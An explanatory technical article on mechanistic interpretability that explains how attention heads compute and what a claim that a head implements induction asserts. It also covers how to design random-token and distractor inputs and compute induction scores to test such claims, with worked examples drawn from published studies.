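# How to show that an attention head implements a claimed algorithm

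## What an attention head computes and what a claim about it asserts

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, often report that a particular head performs a particular function. The best-known example is induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicting whatever came after it. The statement "this head does induction" contains at least four claims, and an experiment can support one of them without settling the others.

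### The computation inside one head

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries, and predicts the next token. Each token enters the model as a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The residual stream at that position starts as this vector, and every later component adds its output to it. Attention heads carry information between positions, while the other main components, the MLP layers, work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix to get a logit for each vocabulary entry, which is that entry's raw score as the next token. A final step turns the logits into probabilities.

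The residual stream is xᵢ at position i, where the model is making its prediction, and xⱼ at position j, which is either i or an earlier position. A head takes four steps.

1. It multiplies xᵢ by a matrix W_Q to get a query, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, and each xⱼ by a matrix W_K to get a key, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ. The score of position j is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the length d of these vectors: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d.
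2. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), where m runs over all positions up to i. The weights are positive and sum to one. Scores of 5, 1 and 1, for example, give weights of about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02.
3. It multiplies each xⱼ by a matrix W_V to get a value, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ, and takes the weighted sum rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
4. It multiplies this sum by an output matrix, hᵢ = W_O rᵢ, and adds hᵢ to the residual stream at position i.

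The weights Aᵢⱼ make up the attention pattern. Saying that a head "attends" to a position means only that the position's weight is large.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote these steps in a form that most later work on heads has taken over. It shows, first of all, why one can talk about a single head: the heads of a layer run in parallel and their outputs simply add up, so each has a contribution of its own that an experimenter can measure or remove. It also shows that where a head attends and what it writes are separate computations. Substituting the definitions into each other gives

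sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ / √d  and  hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ.

The query and key matrices matter only through their product W_Qᵀ W_K. This product is the core of what Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices matter only through their product W_O W_V, the core of the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a position.

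A thought experiment from the same paper illustrates the separation. If we run a model that has only attention heads, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns frozen, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens, layer normalization aside. This is because all the other nonlinearity is in computing the attention patterns. The separation also causes mistakes. If a single head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV circuit receives "keep" but not the current word, "in" or "at".

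### The induction algorithm and its two layers

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates induction with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". When the current token is the second "cat", the algorithm finds the first "cat", moves to the next token, "sat", and predicts "sat" again. For any tokens A and B, the algorithm predicts [B] after [A][B] … [A], so induction also works on random token sequences that never appeared in training.

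One head cannot easily do this alone. Its query at the second "cat" can carry information about "cat", which most naturally matches the key at the first "cat", but the head has to attend to "sat". In the first layer, the key at "sat" carries information about that token and perhaps its position, but not about the tokens before it.

Elhage and colleagues found that trained two-layer models get round this with a pair of heads. At every position, a previous-token head in the first layer puts most of its attention on the preceding token and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. Every position then carries a mark of its predecessor:

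| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | The | cat |
| Mark of predecessor | none | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | The |

In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from these marks. The query at position 9 represents "cat" and matches only the mark at position 3, so the head attends there. Its OV circuit then raises the logit of the token at that position, "sat". Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the output of one head shapes the keys of another. When no mark matched, the heads they studied attended to the first position and did nothing.

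Even this small algorithm has several versions. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, gives one recipe that predicts the token after the most recent match and another that predicts the token that most often follows a match. On the string ACACABA, the first predicts B and the second predicts C. A head that spread its attention evenly over all three matches would also give C more weight than B, so a careful claim specifies what the head does when there are several matches.

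Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer can solve the most-recent version of the task only if its size grows at least in proportion to the input length n. Size here means the number of heads times the width of the vectors times the bits of precision. With two layers, a constant number of heads and a constant width are enough, and the precision need only grow with the logarithm of n, provided the vocabulary has no more than n tokens.

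The proof uses a communication game. Alice holds a string of k bits, Bob holds the index of the one bit he needs, and Alice may send a single message. They interleave their symbols into one input, with Bob's marker just before the bit he wants and again at the very end, so that correct induction at the last position outputs that bit. In a one-layer transformer, Alice's symbols influence the last position only through a few sums per head, which she can compute and send. A small transformer would need only a short message, but no message shorter than k bits works for every possible string, so the transformer cannot be small. "Induction needs two layers" therefore means that a model needs two layers to do induction compactly, though one layer could be enough on short inputs.

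The standard algorithm requires a key that carries the preceding token, and depth is the usual but not the only way to get one. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture to mix each position's key with the previous position's key, in a proportion learned during training. Ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads or made the sharp gain in prediction from context that deeper models make early in training, but one-layer models with the mixed keys did make that gain.

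### Four claims in one

On the cat sentence, "this head does induction" asserts that:

1. at the second "cat", the head attends to "sat";
2. the head's output raises the logit of "sat" in particular;
3. the model's prediction of "sat" depends on the head;
4. the head arrives at "sat" by the stated steps, comparing the current token with the marks that a previous-token head left behind.

Because the QK and OV circuits are separate, a head can attend to the right place and write something else. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that scored 0.85 for attending to the induction target but only 0.20 for copying it. Another head in the same model scored 0.75 for attention and 0.89 for copying. Copying without the right attention is also common. Using a summary statistic of the OV weights, Elhage and colleagues counted 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as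 copying heads, even though one layer is too shallow for the two-head algorithm.

Ablating a head means replacing its output with zeros, an average, or its value on another input, while the rest of the model runs as usual. The resulting change in the model's predictions measures how much they depend on that head.

Showing that a model depends on a head does not show what the head computes. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task in which the model sees four random words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Three of the five heads with the largest effects are in the first layer. Keys in that layer cannot yet contain information about the preceding token, so whatever these heads contribute to copying, they do not search for predecessor marks. A head can also attend and write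 exactly as the algorithm requires even though ablating it barely affects the model's performance, because other heads do the same work.

The claim about steps is the hardest to establish, because different steps can produce the same attention and output. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second method in GPT-2, which adds information about position to the residual stream. In the cat sentence, an earlier head would attend from the second "cat" back to the first and copy its position, 2, into the residual stream at the second "cat". The induction head's query would shift that 2 to a 3, so the head would attend to "sat" at position 3 and predict "sat" without using a previous-token head. An experimenter who looked only at where the head attends and what it writes could not tell the two methods apart.

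The two-head account is also incomplete for the small model it came from. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a software bug that had distorted their diagram of which heads feed which. The previous-token head is still central in the corrected diagram, but two of the induction heads draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. They had already noted that some models develop such heads, presumably to match on more than one preceding token. "Compares the current token with each position's predecessor" therefore describes the minimal version of the algorithm, and a trained head may do more.

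### Two definitions of an induction head

The term "induction head" has had two meanings almost from the start. Elhage and colleagues used it for heads in small attention-only models whose workings they had traced in the weights. In these heads, the keys are built from a previous-token head's output, the QK circuit matches equal tokens, and the OV circuit copies. Less than three months later, Olsson and colleagues admitted that the earlier usage had been vague, more a label for "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms" than a definition. They wanted to study much larger models with MLP layers, where they could not analyse the weights in the same way, so they defined the term by behaviour. By their definition, an induction head is any head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that induction predicts next and raises that token's logit.

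The behavioural definition covers claims 1 and 2, but only for one artificial kind of input. It does not cover whether the model depends on the head or how the head finds its target. The mechanistic definition includes the steps the head uses to find its target, but applying it requires tracing those steps.

Confusing the two definitions produces disagreements that are only about terminology. Suppose one researcher finds that a head deep in a large model passes the random-token test and calls it an induction head. A colleague traces the head's inputs, finds no previous-token head among them, and denies that it is an induction head. Both have described the model correctly, and they can resolve the disagreement by stating which definition each is using.

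False agreement is also common. For example, an article introduces induction heads as the two-head circuit and then cites evidence that they matter in large models. That evidence concerns heads that researchers identified by behaviour, but readers come away believing that someone has traced the circuit in large models. Olsson and colleagues wrote that they could not trace it in models with MLP layers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex than the two-head version, but holds that the core principle carries over. It calls the pair of heads the "induction circuit", which helps distinguish the mechanism from the behaviour.

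Some recent work narrows the behavioural definition further, to attention alone. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) identifies induction heads by the average attention they give to the induction target over 1,000 random sequences. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends this choice because earlier pruning experiments suggested that nearly all heads have some ability to copy, so a copying measure does little to distinguish induction heads from others. This is a fair reason to search for candidates by attention, but it does not show that a given candidate copies. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads to the training examples that promote them, found that a measure based on attention alone performed worse than one based on the whole head.

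### A ladder of claims

Huang ranks claims about heads in five levels of strength, which can be illustrated with induction. The weakest is correlation, which exists if the head attends strongly to the earlier "sat" whenever the model predicts "sat". Next is decodability, which means that a simple classifier can read the coming token from the head's output, whether or not the model uses that information. The third level, an intervention effect, means that ablating the head makes the prediction worse. The fourth, a specific causal contribution, requires that ablation hurt copying more than it hurts unrelated tasks. The strongest claim, a mechanistic role, specifies what the head computes and from which inputs.

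Huang's own results reach only the third rung. Ablating the five selected heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 nats (natural-log units) on examples not used to select them, compared with 0.029 for randomly drawn heads. The evidence that the heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak, and weaker in a larger rerun. Huang therefore declines to say that the heads "compute induction".

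An intervention can change a model's output even when much of the effect is not specific to the claimed mechanism. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether models reuse the cause of an answer when they explain it, and found a direction in one model's activations that predicted the cause very well and changed the output when edited. However, a direction fitted to scrambled labels with the same procedure reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect.

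Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reach a similar ordering from causal inference, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence at one level does not support claims at the next. An ablation over a set of prompts supports a claim about the average change on those prompts, but it does not establish that the model performs the computation only in that head, or what an untried intervention would have done on a particular prompt. They cite "What does this head do?" as a question whose target is left implicit.

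The ladder ranks claims by strength, but experiments don't have to test them in that order. In small attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues could read much of the induction algorithm directly from the weights, which gives evidence about its steps without ablation. That method is mostly unavailable for a head in a large model with MLP layers, so the evidence has to come from measurements of attention, output and the effects of intervention.

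## Designing inputs that separate the claimed algorithm from its rivals

When a head attends from the second "cat" to "sat" in "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it may be doing induction, but several simpler rules would produce the same attention. "Sat" often follows "cat" in English, so the head could be relying on word-pair (bigram) statistics learned in training. Grammar calls for a verb after "The cat", and "sat" is the only verb in the text so far. The topic also makes "sat" likely. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs inputs on which they predict different attention patterns, and should write down the predictions before looking at the head.

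Using more natural text doesn't solve the problem, because the words repeated in it were usually likely anyway. Even exact copying has more than one possible mechanism. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) had language models copy lists of ten words, then ablated the heads that copy one token at a time. Llama-2-7b could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it copied English words as well as before, because other heads that carry the meaning of whole words were enough. A model's success at repeating an English sentence is therefore weak evidence of what any one head does.

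### Why researchers repeat random tokens

The standard input for testing whether a head is an induction head is a sequence of random tokens shown two or more times. Olsson and colleagues built this into their definition of an induction head to exclude a head that "heuristically attends to previous tokens which could plausibly slot in". Bigrams, grammar and topic are almost useless for predicting the next token in a random sequence, so only the earlier copy helps. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives much the same reason. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) still uses the method, scoring heads on 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. Because the test does not depend on what the token vectors encode, that paper could also apply it to models with newly initialised token vectors.

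Testing a head on random tokens still involves design choices. Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated the sequence four times and put a start-of-sequence token in front. The start token matters because many heads attend to it when there is no match. Without it, some heads that matched prefixes on real text scored anomalously low.

There are good reasons to leave both very common and very rare tokens out of test sequences. Common tokens, such as commas and "the", attract attention that has little to do with the sequence. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where the 1,024 heads of the open model Mistral-7B attend in passages from four novels. Function tokens at least 65 positions back received 17.3 per cent of the attention, not counting attention sinks (positions that receive much attention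 whatever the content). The first line break in a passage had the same abnormally large internal vector as the start token, so a stray line break could act as a sink in the middle of a test sequence.

Very rare tokens cause a different problem, because a working head could fail on them if the model saw them too rarely in training to learn useful vectors for them. Feucht and colleagues avoid such tokens by shuffling the tokens of a real document. But this brings back common tokens. "The" may occur a dozen times in a shuffled document, each time with a different successor, so the experimenter should test only at tokens that occur once in each copy.

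Random order does not remove every association between words either. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 500 common English words in random order, then repeated one of them. If the repeated word is "blue", a model may predict "sky" wherever "sky" appears in the list. They therefore averaged over 5,000 random orders, always repeating the word from the same position in the list. This averaged out the effect of meaning and left any effect of position.

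### A worked example

Take five random tokens, written here as letters, and repeat them after a start token, BOS:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | BOS | k | q | m | t | z | k | q | m | t | z |

The query is the second m, at position 8. Induction finds the earlier m at position 3 and attends to the t after it, at position 4. The table below gives the predictions of this rule and six rivals. Its last column uses a longer sequence, BOS k q m t z w p k q m t z w p, in which the second m is at position 10.

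| Rule | Where the head attends | Five tokens repeated | Seven tokens repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | the token after the earlier match | 4 (t) | 4 (t) |
| Duplicate-token | the earlier match itself | 3 (m) | 3 (m) |
| Anti-induction | the token before the earlier match | 2 (q) | 2 (q) |
| Previous-token | one position back | 7 (q) | 9 (q) |
| First-token | the start of the sequence | 0 (BOS) | 0 (BOS) |
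| Fixed offset | four positions back | 4 (t) | 6 (w) |
| Halfway | half the query's position number | 4 (t) | 5 (z) |

The anti-induction rule comes from *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), which scores heads for both directions of copying. An anti-induction head finds the same match as an induction head but retrieves the token to the left of the match.

One set of sequences can test for several claimed algorithms at once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small works out which of two people in a sentence receives something, measured induction, duplicate-token and previous-token attention on the same sequences of repeated random tokens. Heads 3.0 and 0.1 (layer, then head), which the study had already labelled duplicate-token heads, were among the three with the highest duplicate-token scores.

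On the five-token sequence, the fixed-offset rule and the halfway rule are both indistinguishable from induction. Testing other query tokens eliminates the halfway rule but not the fixed-offset rule. When a sequence of N tokens is immediately repeated, the induction target is N − 1 positions back from every query in the second copy, so averaging over that copy still doesn't separate the fixed-offset rule from induction. Bajaj and colleagues computed their induction scores on 1,000 tokens shown twice, so every target was 999 positions back.

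This matters most for short repeats of a single length. Heads that favour positions a few tokens back are ordinary. In Oskin's count, positions two to eight back received 18.1 per cent of the attention outside sinks. A head that picked out the position 999 back without using content would be strange. Mixing the lengths of short repeats takes almost no extra effort.

### Positional shortcuts in trained models

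*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) studies when training produces a positional rule instead of induction. In its task, a sequence consists of ℓ₁ irrelevant tokens, a trigger token and its output, ℓ₂ more irrelevant tokens, and the trigger again, after which the model has to supply the output. If ℓ₁ = ℓ₂, the output is always at the midpoint of the sequence, so a model that ignores the trigger and attends to the midpoint scores 100 per cent. The five-token example has the same flaw, because three tokens come before the first m and three come between t and the second m.

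Which rule the model learns depends on how varied the gaps are in training. Kawata and colleagues measure this with a ratio. If a gap of length ℓ occurs with probability p(ℓ), the ratio is

R = max [p(ℓ)/ℓ] / Σ [p(ℓ)/ℓ],

where both the maximum and the sum run over all gap lengths in the training data. A single gap length gives R = 1, while gaps spread evenly from 10 to 19 give about 0.14. For a simplified one-layer transformer whose input already includes each token's predecessor, they proved that a low enough R leads to induction, which then works for any pair of gaps. A high R leads to a model that fails on some sequences with unequal gaps. Both thresholds shrink in proportion to one over the number of possible trigger tokens, so more triggers require more varied gaps.

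The result also shows that varying sequence length is not always enough. The study's training sequences varied in length, but the two gaps within each sequence were always equal, so the midpoint rule worked on all of them. A test should vary the two gaps independently, for example by putting a random number of unrelated tokens before the first copy and another random number between the copies.

Even then, these inputs cannot rule out the position-copying version of induction that GPT-2 may use, because it attends to the right token at every length and gap. Only interventions inside the model can rule it out.

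### Adding distractors

When a sequence is repeated exactly, many matching rules pick out the same token. The token after the earlier m, which is t, follows a one-token match (m), a two-token match (q m) and a three-token match (k q m), and is also the only t before the query. To separate these rules, the experimenter adds distractors, which are tokens placed so that a rival rule would attend to them. In each sequence below, the query is the last token, and the numbers are positions.

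| Condition | Sequence | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Two successors | BOS k m t z q m w p m | Latest match: w (7). Average over matches: t (3) and w (7) equally. |
| Successor without its trigger | BOS k m t z q t w p m | Induction: only the t at 3. Attraction to t itself: the t at 3 and the t at 6. |
| Near-synonym | BOS k big t z q large w p big | Exact match: t (3). Match by meaning: t (3) and w (7). |
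| Shuffled second copy | BOS k q m t z q t k z m | Induction: t (4). Duplicate-token: m (3). Fixed offset of four: q (6). |
| Two-token context | BOS x m t z y m w p x m | Two-token match: t (3). One-token match: t (3) and w (7) equally, or w alone if the latest match wins. |

The letters and the order of the competing pairs should both change from trial to trial. If "m w" always came last, a preference for recent positions would look like a preference for w.

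**Two successors.** This condition shows which match the head uses when there are several. That may not be the latest one. Oskin examined 16 heads in Mistral-7B that read from earlier occurrences of the current token, and compared them with a simple rule that picks the occurrence with the longest run of matching tokens before it. In the cases where the heads' choice gave the model's actual prediction and the rule's choice did not, the heads chose the latest occurrence only 35 to 40 per cent of the time. Often their choice came from the same scene of the novel. For example, to complete "to pay the", the heads drew on "to tell the coach" a little earlier. These cases are a selected tenth or so of the total, and Oskin ablated no heads, but they are enough reason to test whether a head uses the latest match.

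**A successor without its trigger**, such as the extra t at position 6, tests whether the head attends to t because of the token itself, whatever came before it. A stricter version also replaces the first m, so that t is present but the query has no earlier match. An induction head of the kind found in small models should then attend to the first position. Other versions of the algorithm behave differently. For example, the most-recent recipe in *The Transformer Cookbook* outputs the current symbol. The claim should include the behaviour expected when there is no match.

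**Near-synonym.** Olsson and colleagues suspected that heads in large models match similar tokens as well as identical ones. If a head attends to w when the query is "big", it is still doing something like induction, but "finds an earlier occurrence of the current token" is too narrow a description. Replacing the first "big" with an unrelated word gives a cleaner test, because only a match by meaning can then lead to w. Distance also needs control, because the head could miss a synonym just because it is too far away. In Oskin's tests of whole models, a question that described an item without naming it nearly always succeeded when the item was about 1,000 tokens back and almost never at 32,000.

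A head might also match by category rather than by exact token. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) split the weights of GPT-2 small into small components. One component in induction head 5.5 responded to tokens that follow a name, but did not appear to distinguish between names. The paper treats this as a limit of its decomposition, but a head that did work this way would pass any test containing a single name. It would fail a test containing two names, each followed by a different token.

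Feucht and colleagues found that when text repeats, token-copying heads attend to the next token in the earlier copy, while heads that copy whole words attend to the last token of the next word. If that word is "windowpane", which Llama-2-7b splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token-copying heads attend to "window" and word-copying heads attend to "ane". A repeated sequence of single random tokens can't separate the two, because the next token is also the end of the next word-like unit. Feucht and colleagues therefore placed a multi-token name after the first copy of the random tokens and measured where each head attends at the end of the second copy.

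**Shuffling the second copy** keeps every one-token match but breaks the longer ones and puts the targets at irregular distances. In the example, the five queries from position 6 onwards have their targets 3, 2, 6, 3 and 6 positions back. A head that matches one token should do as well as on an exact copy, one that needs a longer match should do worse, and one that follows a fixed offset should fail. The model's accuracy isn't a useful measure here because the shuffled order no longer follows the earlier copy, so a head that does induction perfectly promotes the wrong next token.

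Trained heads often use more than one token of context. Oskin measured how much attention each head in Mistral-7B gave to tokens that follow a match, relative to the head's average attention at the same distance. Across all heads, tokens after a one-token match received 1.71 times the average, those after a two-token match 3.80 times, and those after a match of three or more tokens about 4.6 times. For one head in layer 18, the ratio was 20.7 after one-token matches and 176.3 after two-token matches. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing an induction head's attention with an idealised rule in a two-layer model. Exact one-token matching plus attention to the first token recovered about 65 per cent of the loss caused by ablating the head, and two-token matching recovered a further 10 per cent.

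In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) give a quantitative prediction for this condition. They proved that a two-layer transformer can give each earlier position a weight that grows exponentially with the overlap between its context and the current one. For a two-token context, the weight before normalisation is exp(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂). Here m₁ is 1 if the current token matches and 0 otherwise, m₂ is the same for the token before it, and β₁ and β₂ set how much each match counts. The transformers they trained on synthetic sequences showed the predicted attention patterns.

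If β₁ = β₂ = 2, a full match has weight e⁴, about 54.6, and a one-token match has weight e², about 7.4. In the two-token sequence above, t would get 88 per cent of the attention that t and w share. The remaining 12 per cent would be part of the algorithm, but an experimenter who expected t to get all of the attention would wrongly count it as error. The formula also implies that eight one-token matches together outweigh a single full match, and that a context sharing only the older token, such as "x n" when the query context is "x m", should attract some attention. A head that checks the older token only if the current token matches would ignore that context. Both predictions are easy to test with further distractors.

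### Randomised labels in multiple-choice questions

The same method works for heads unrelated to induction. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. They found "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. They suspected that these heads select the Nth item in a list. But on ordinary questions the second option is always B, so a head that had learned something specific to the token "B" would behave the same way.

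To test whether the heads use list position or the particular letters A to D, the researchers first compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions, using ordinary questions labelled A to D. On such questions, the compressed heads worked as well as the full ones. Changing the separators between the options or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when random capital letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads therefore seem to rely partly on list position and partly on the particular letters.

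They also tried the digits 1 to 4 as labels, but Chinchilla did badly with these even without intervention, so this test could show little about how its heads do the task. The third rival was that the heads attend to a fixed position in the text. To test this, they used prompts of different lengths. Queries and keys taken from one prompt still worked in another whose labels were in different positions, which partly rules out this rival. Finally, they made up questions that needed no knowledge, such as which option equals a given random token, and found that largely the same heads were involved.

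Later research supports the mixed verdict. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes work in which models appear to find the answer's place in the list of options and then look up the symbol there, which is close to the Nth-item idea. But *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that, in models that answer questions about images, label-copying heads attend more decisively to some sets of labels than to others, and that accuracy is higher with those sets. An experiment should therefore use several random label sets, since any single replacement for A to D may be unusually easy or hard.

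### What random sequences cost

Models almost never see repeated random tokens in training, so a head's behaviour on them may differ from its usual behaviour. A head that tracks meaning or grammar in ordinary text may do plain induction on random tokens because no other pattern is available. Passing a test on repeated random tokens shows that the head can do induction on arbitrary tokens, but how often it does so in ordinary text has to be measured separately.

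A head can also fail the test even if it implements the algorithm on some inputs. *Interpretability in the Wild* identified head 0.10 of GPT-2 small as a duplicate-token head in sentences about people, but it did not behave like one on random tokens. On ordinary web text, the head attended mostly to the current token, but when that token was a repeated name, it also attended to the name's earlier occurrence. Random sequences rarely contain names, so they rarely triggered this behavior.

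Matched pairs of ordinary prompts can help test whether a head follows the claimed algorithm or responds to word statistics or grammar. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) compared phrases that repeat an item, like the one in its title, with control prompts. Heads in Llama-2-7b that earlier work had identified as important for induction attended strongly to the repeated item in the main prompts but not in the controls. Word statistics and grammar cannot explain this difference if both versions share them.

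## Scoring where the head attends

An experimenter can then use the test sequences to measure how much attention a head gives to the position that induction predicts. This tests only the first of the four claims, that the head attends to the right token.

### The prefix-matching score

The usual measure is the prefix-matching score of Olsson and colleagues. To compute it, they repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged the attention from the tokens in the last three copies to their induction targets. They used ten such sequences, for a total of 750 queries.

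They mistakenly describe the target of the attention score as "the tokens that preceded the same token in earlier repeats". In the sequence BOS k q m t z k q m t z, the token that preceded the earlier m is q, but induction predicts t, the token that followed it. Anyone who took the description literally would measure anti-induction.

The paper's change log shows how this happened. The original text described targets as tokens "preceded by the current token", which is correct, since m precedes t. In September 2022, Olsson and colleagues replaced this wording because they thought it was an error. Their formal definition of prefix matching now has the same reversal, although the sentence after it still gives the right target, the token that induction would suggest comes next.

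The mistake seems to affect only the prose. In small attention-only models, the score correlated well with a weight-based measure of how strongly a head matches the current token to the marks left by previous-token heads. A head that matches those marks attends to t, not q. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applied the score to a 66-billion-parameter model, and its pseudo-code also finds each earlier occurrence of the current token and adds one to its position.

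The name of the score is ambiguous too. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses "prefix matching score" for attention to the earlier [A] itself, and a perfect induction head would score zero on that measure. A formula avoids these problems. For N tokens shown twice, Bajaj and colleagues define the induction score as

I = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed from i = N + 1 to i = 2N − 1,

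where a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j, and the first copy occupies positions 1 to N. The token at position i occurred earlier at i − N, so its successor is at i − N + 1. The sum leaves out the last token because its successor is in the second copy.

*Interpretability in the Wild* used the same offset, scoring attention from position i to position i − 99 on sequences of 100 tokens. Scores for rival rules use other offsets. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), the duplicate-token score uses i − N and the previous-token score uses i − 1. The literal reading of Olsson and colleagues' sentence gives i − N − 1.

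### Computing a score by hand

In the example above, N is 5, so the formula uses the queries at positions 6 to 9 and their targets at positions 2 to 5. Suppose a head distributes its attention like this:

| Query | Start token | Earlier match | Induction target | All other positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k (6) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| q (7) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| m (8) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
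| t (9) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The induction score is (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.625. The duplicate-token score over the same queries is about 0.06. Under the literal reading, this head would score at most 0.125, and more than half of that would come from the start token, which precedes the first k.

When a sequence has more than two copies, a token can have several targets. Each token in the fourth copy has three. With four copies, there are twice as many query-target pairs as queries, and each query's attention sums to 1, so averaging over pairs would cap the score at 0.5. Olsson and colleagues report a head that scored 0.85, so they must have added up each query's attention to all its targets before averaging. The pseudo-code in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* does this, and so does *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), which repeats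 50 tokens four times.

Adding up the attention to all the targets also avoids favouring heads that attend more to one match than another. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B attend more to the token after the first occurrence of a repeated token, while others attend more to the token after the last. A score that counted only the most recent match would miss the heads that attend to the first.

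Other variants change what a score of 1 would mean. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) divides the attention on induction targets by all the attention in the sequence. If that total includes attention from the start token and the first copy, which have nothing to match, a perfect head scores 5/11, or 0.45, on the example above. Feucht and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position and rescale the results to sum to one, so a position with a small value vector counts for little. So a score of 0.4 can mean a nearly perfect head in one paper and a mediocre one in another.

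### What happens without a start token

Olsson and colleagues put a start token in their prefix-matching test but left it out of their copying test by mistake. This matters because when there is no match, heads often attend to the first position, as the Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* also describes.

Without a start token, the first random token takes its position, which can raise or lower the induction score. Suppose that at the second m, a head's scores before softmax are 5 for the target, 4 for the start token and 0 for the other seven positions. The target then gets 0.71 of the attention. If we remove the start token and the first k scores 0 like the rest, the target's share rises to 0.95. If the first k instead becomes the position the head attends to by default and scores 6, the target's share falls to 0.27. In the second case, we would expect the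 anomalously low scores that Olsson and colleagues describe.

The first random token, k, also has content that the head can match and copy. A head that always attends to the first position looks like a duplicate-token head whenever k recurs, which gives it a duplicate-token score of 0.04 on a 25-token sequence. The head may also raise the logit of k, which distorts a copying score. The safest token to put first is the one that began the model's training documents. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* uses an end-of-sequence token there.

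### Attention relative to a baseline

A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing what a head that spread its attention evenly would score. On Bajaj and colleagues' sequences of 1,000 tokens shown twice, that baseline is about 0.0007. But the average scores they report for base models range from 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 in Mistral-7B, and they say most heads in a model score similarly. If these were raw values of their formula, a typical head in Mistral-7B would give over half its attention to a single token 999 positions back. Other studies find that only a small minority of heads do anything like this, so the reported scores have probably been rescaled.

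Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, compares attention with a baseline directly. The test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing a random pair A B among filler tokens and ending with a second A. Xu defines selectivity as

selectivity = (attention to the target) / (1/(T − k)),

where T is the number of tokens and k is the number of target positions. The denominator is meant to be the attention that an average position would get. Xu computes the ratio for six patterns: induction, previous-token, duplicate-token, first-token, attention to the current token, and attention to the positions two to five back. A head needs a ratio of at least 30 to be labelled with a pattern, 50 to count as part of the induction circuit, and 100 for the previous-token circuit.

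With 256 tokens and one target, the formula multiplies the target's attention by 255. A ratio of 30 therefore means that the target receives 0.12 of the attention, and a ratio of 50 means that it receives 0.20. The share needed to reach these thresholds depends on the length of the sequence. A ratio of 50 would require half of the attention on a sequence of 101 tokens, and no head could reach it on a sequence of 50.

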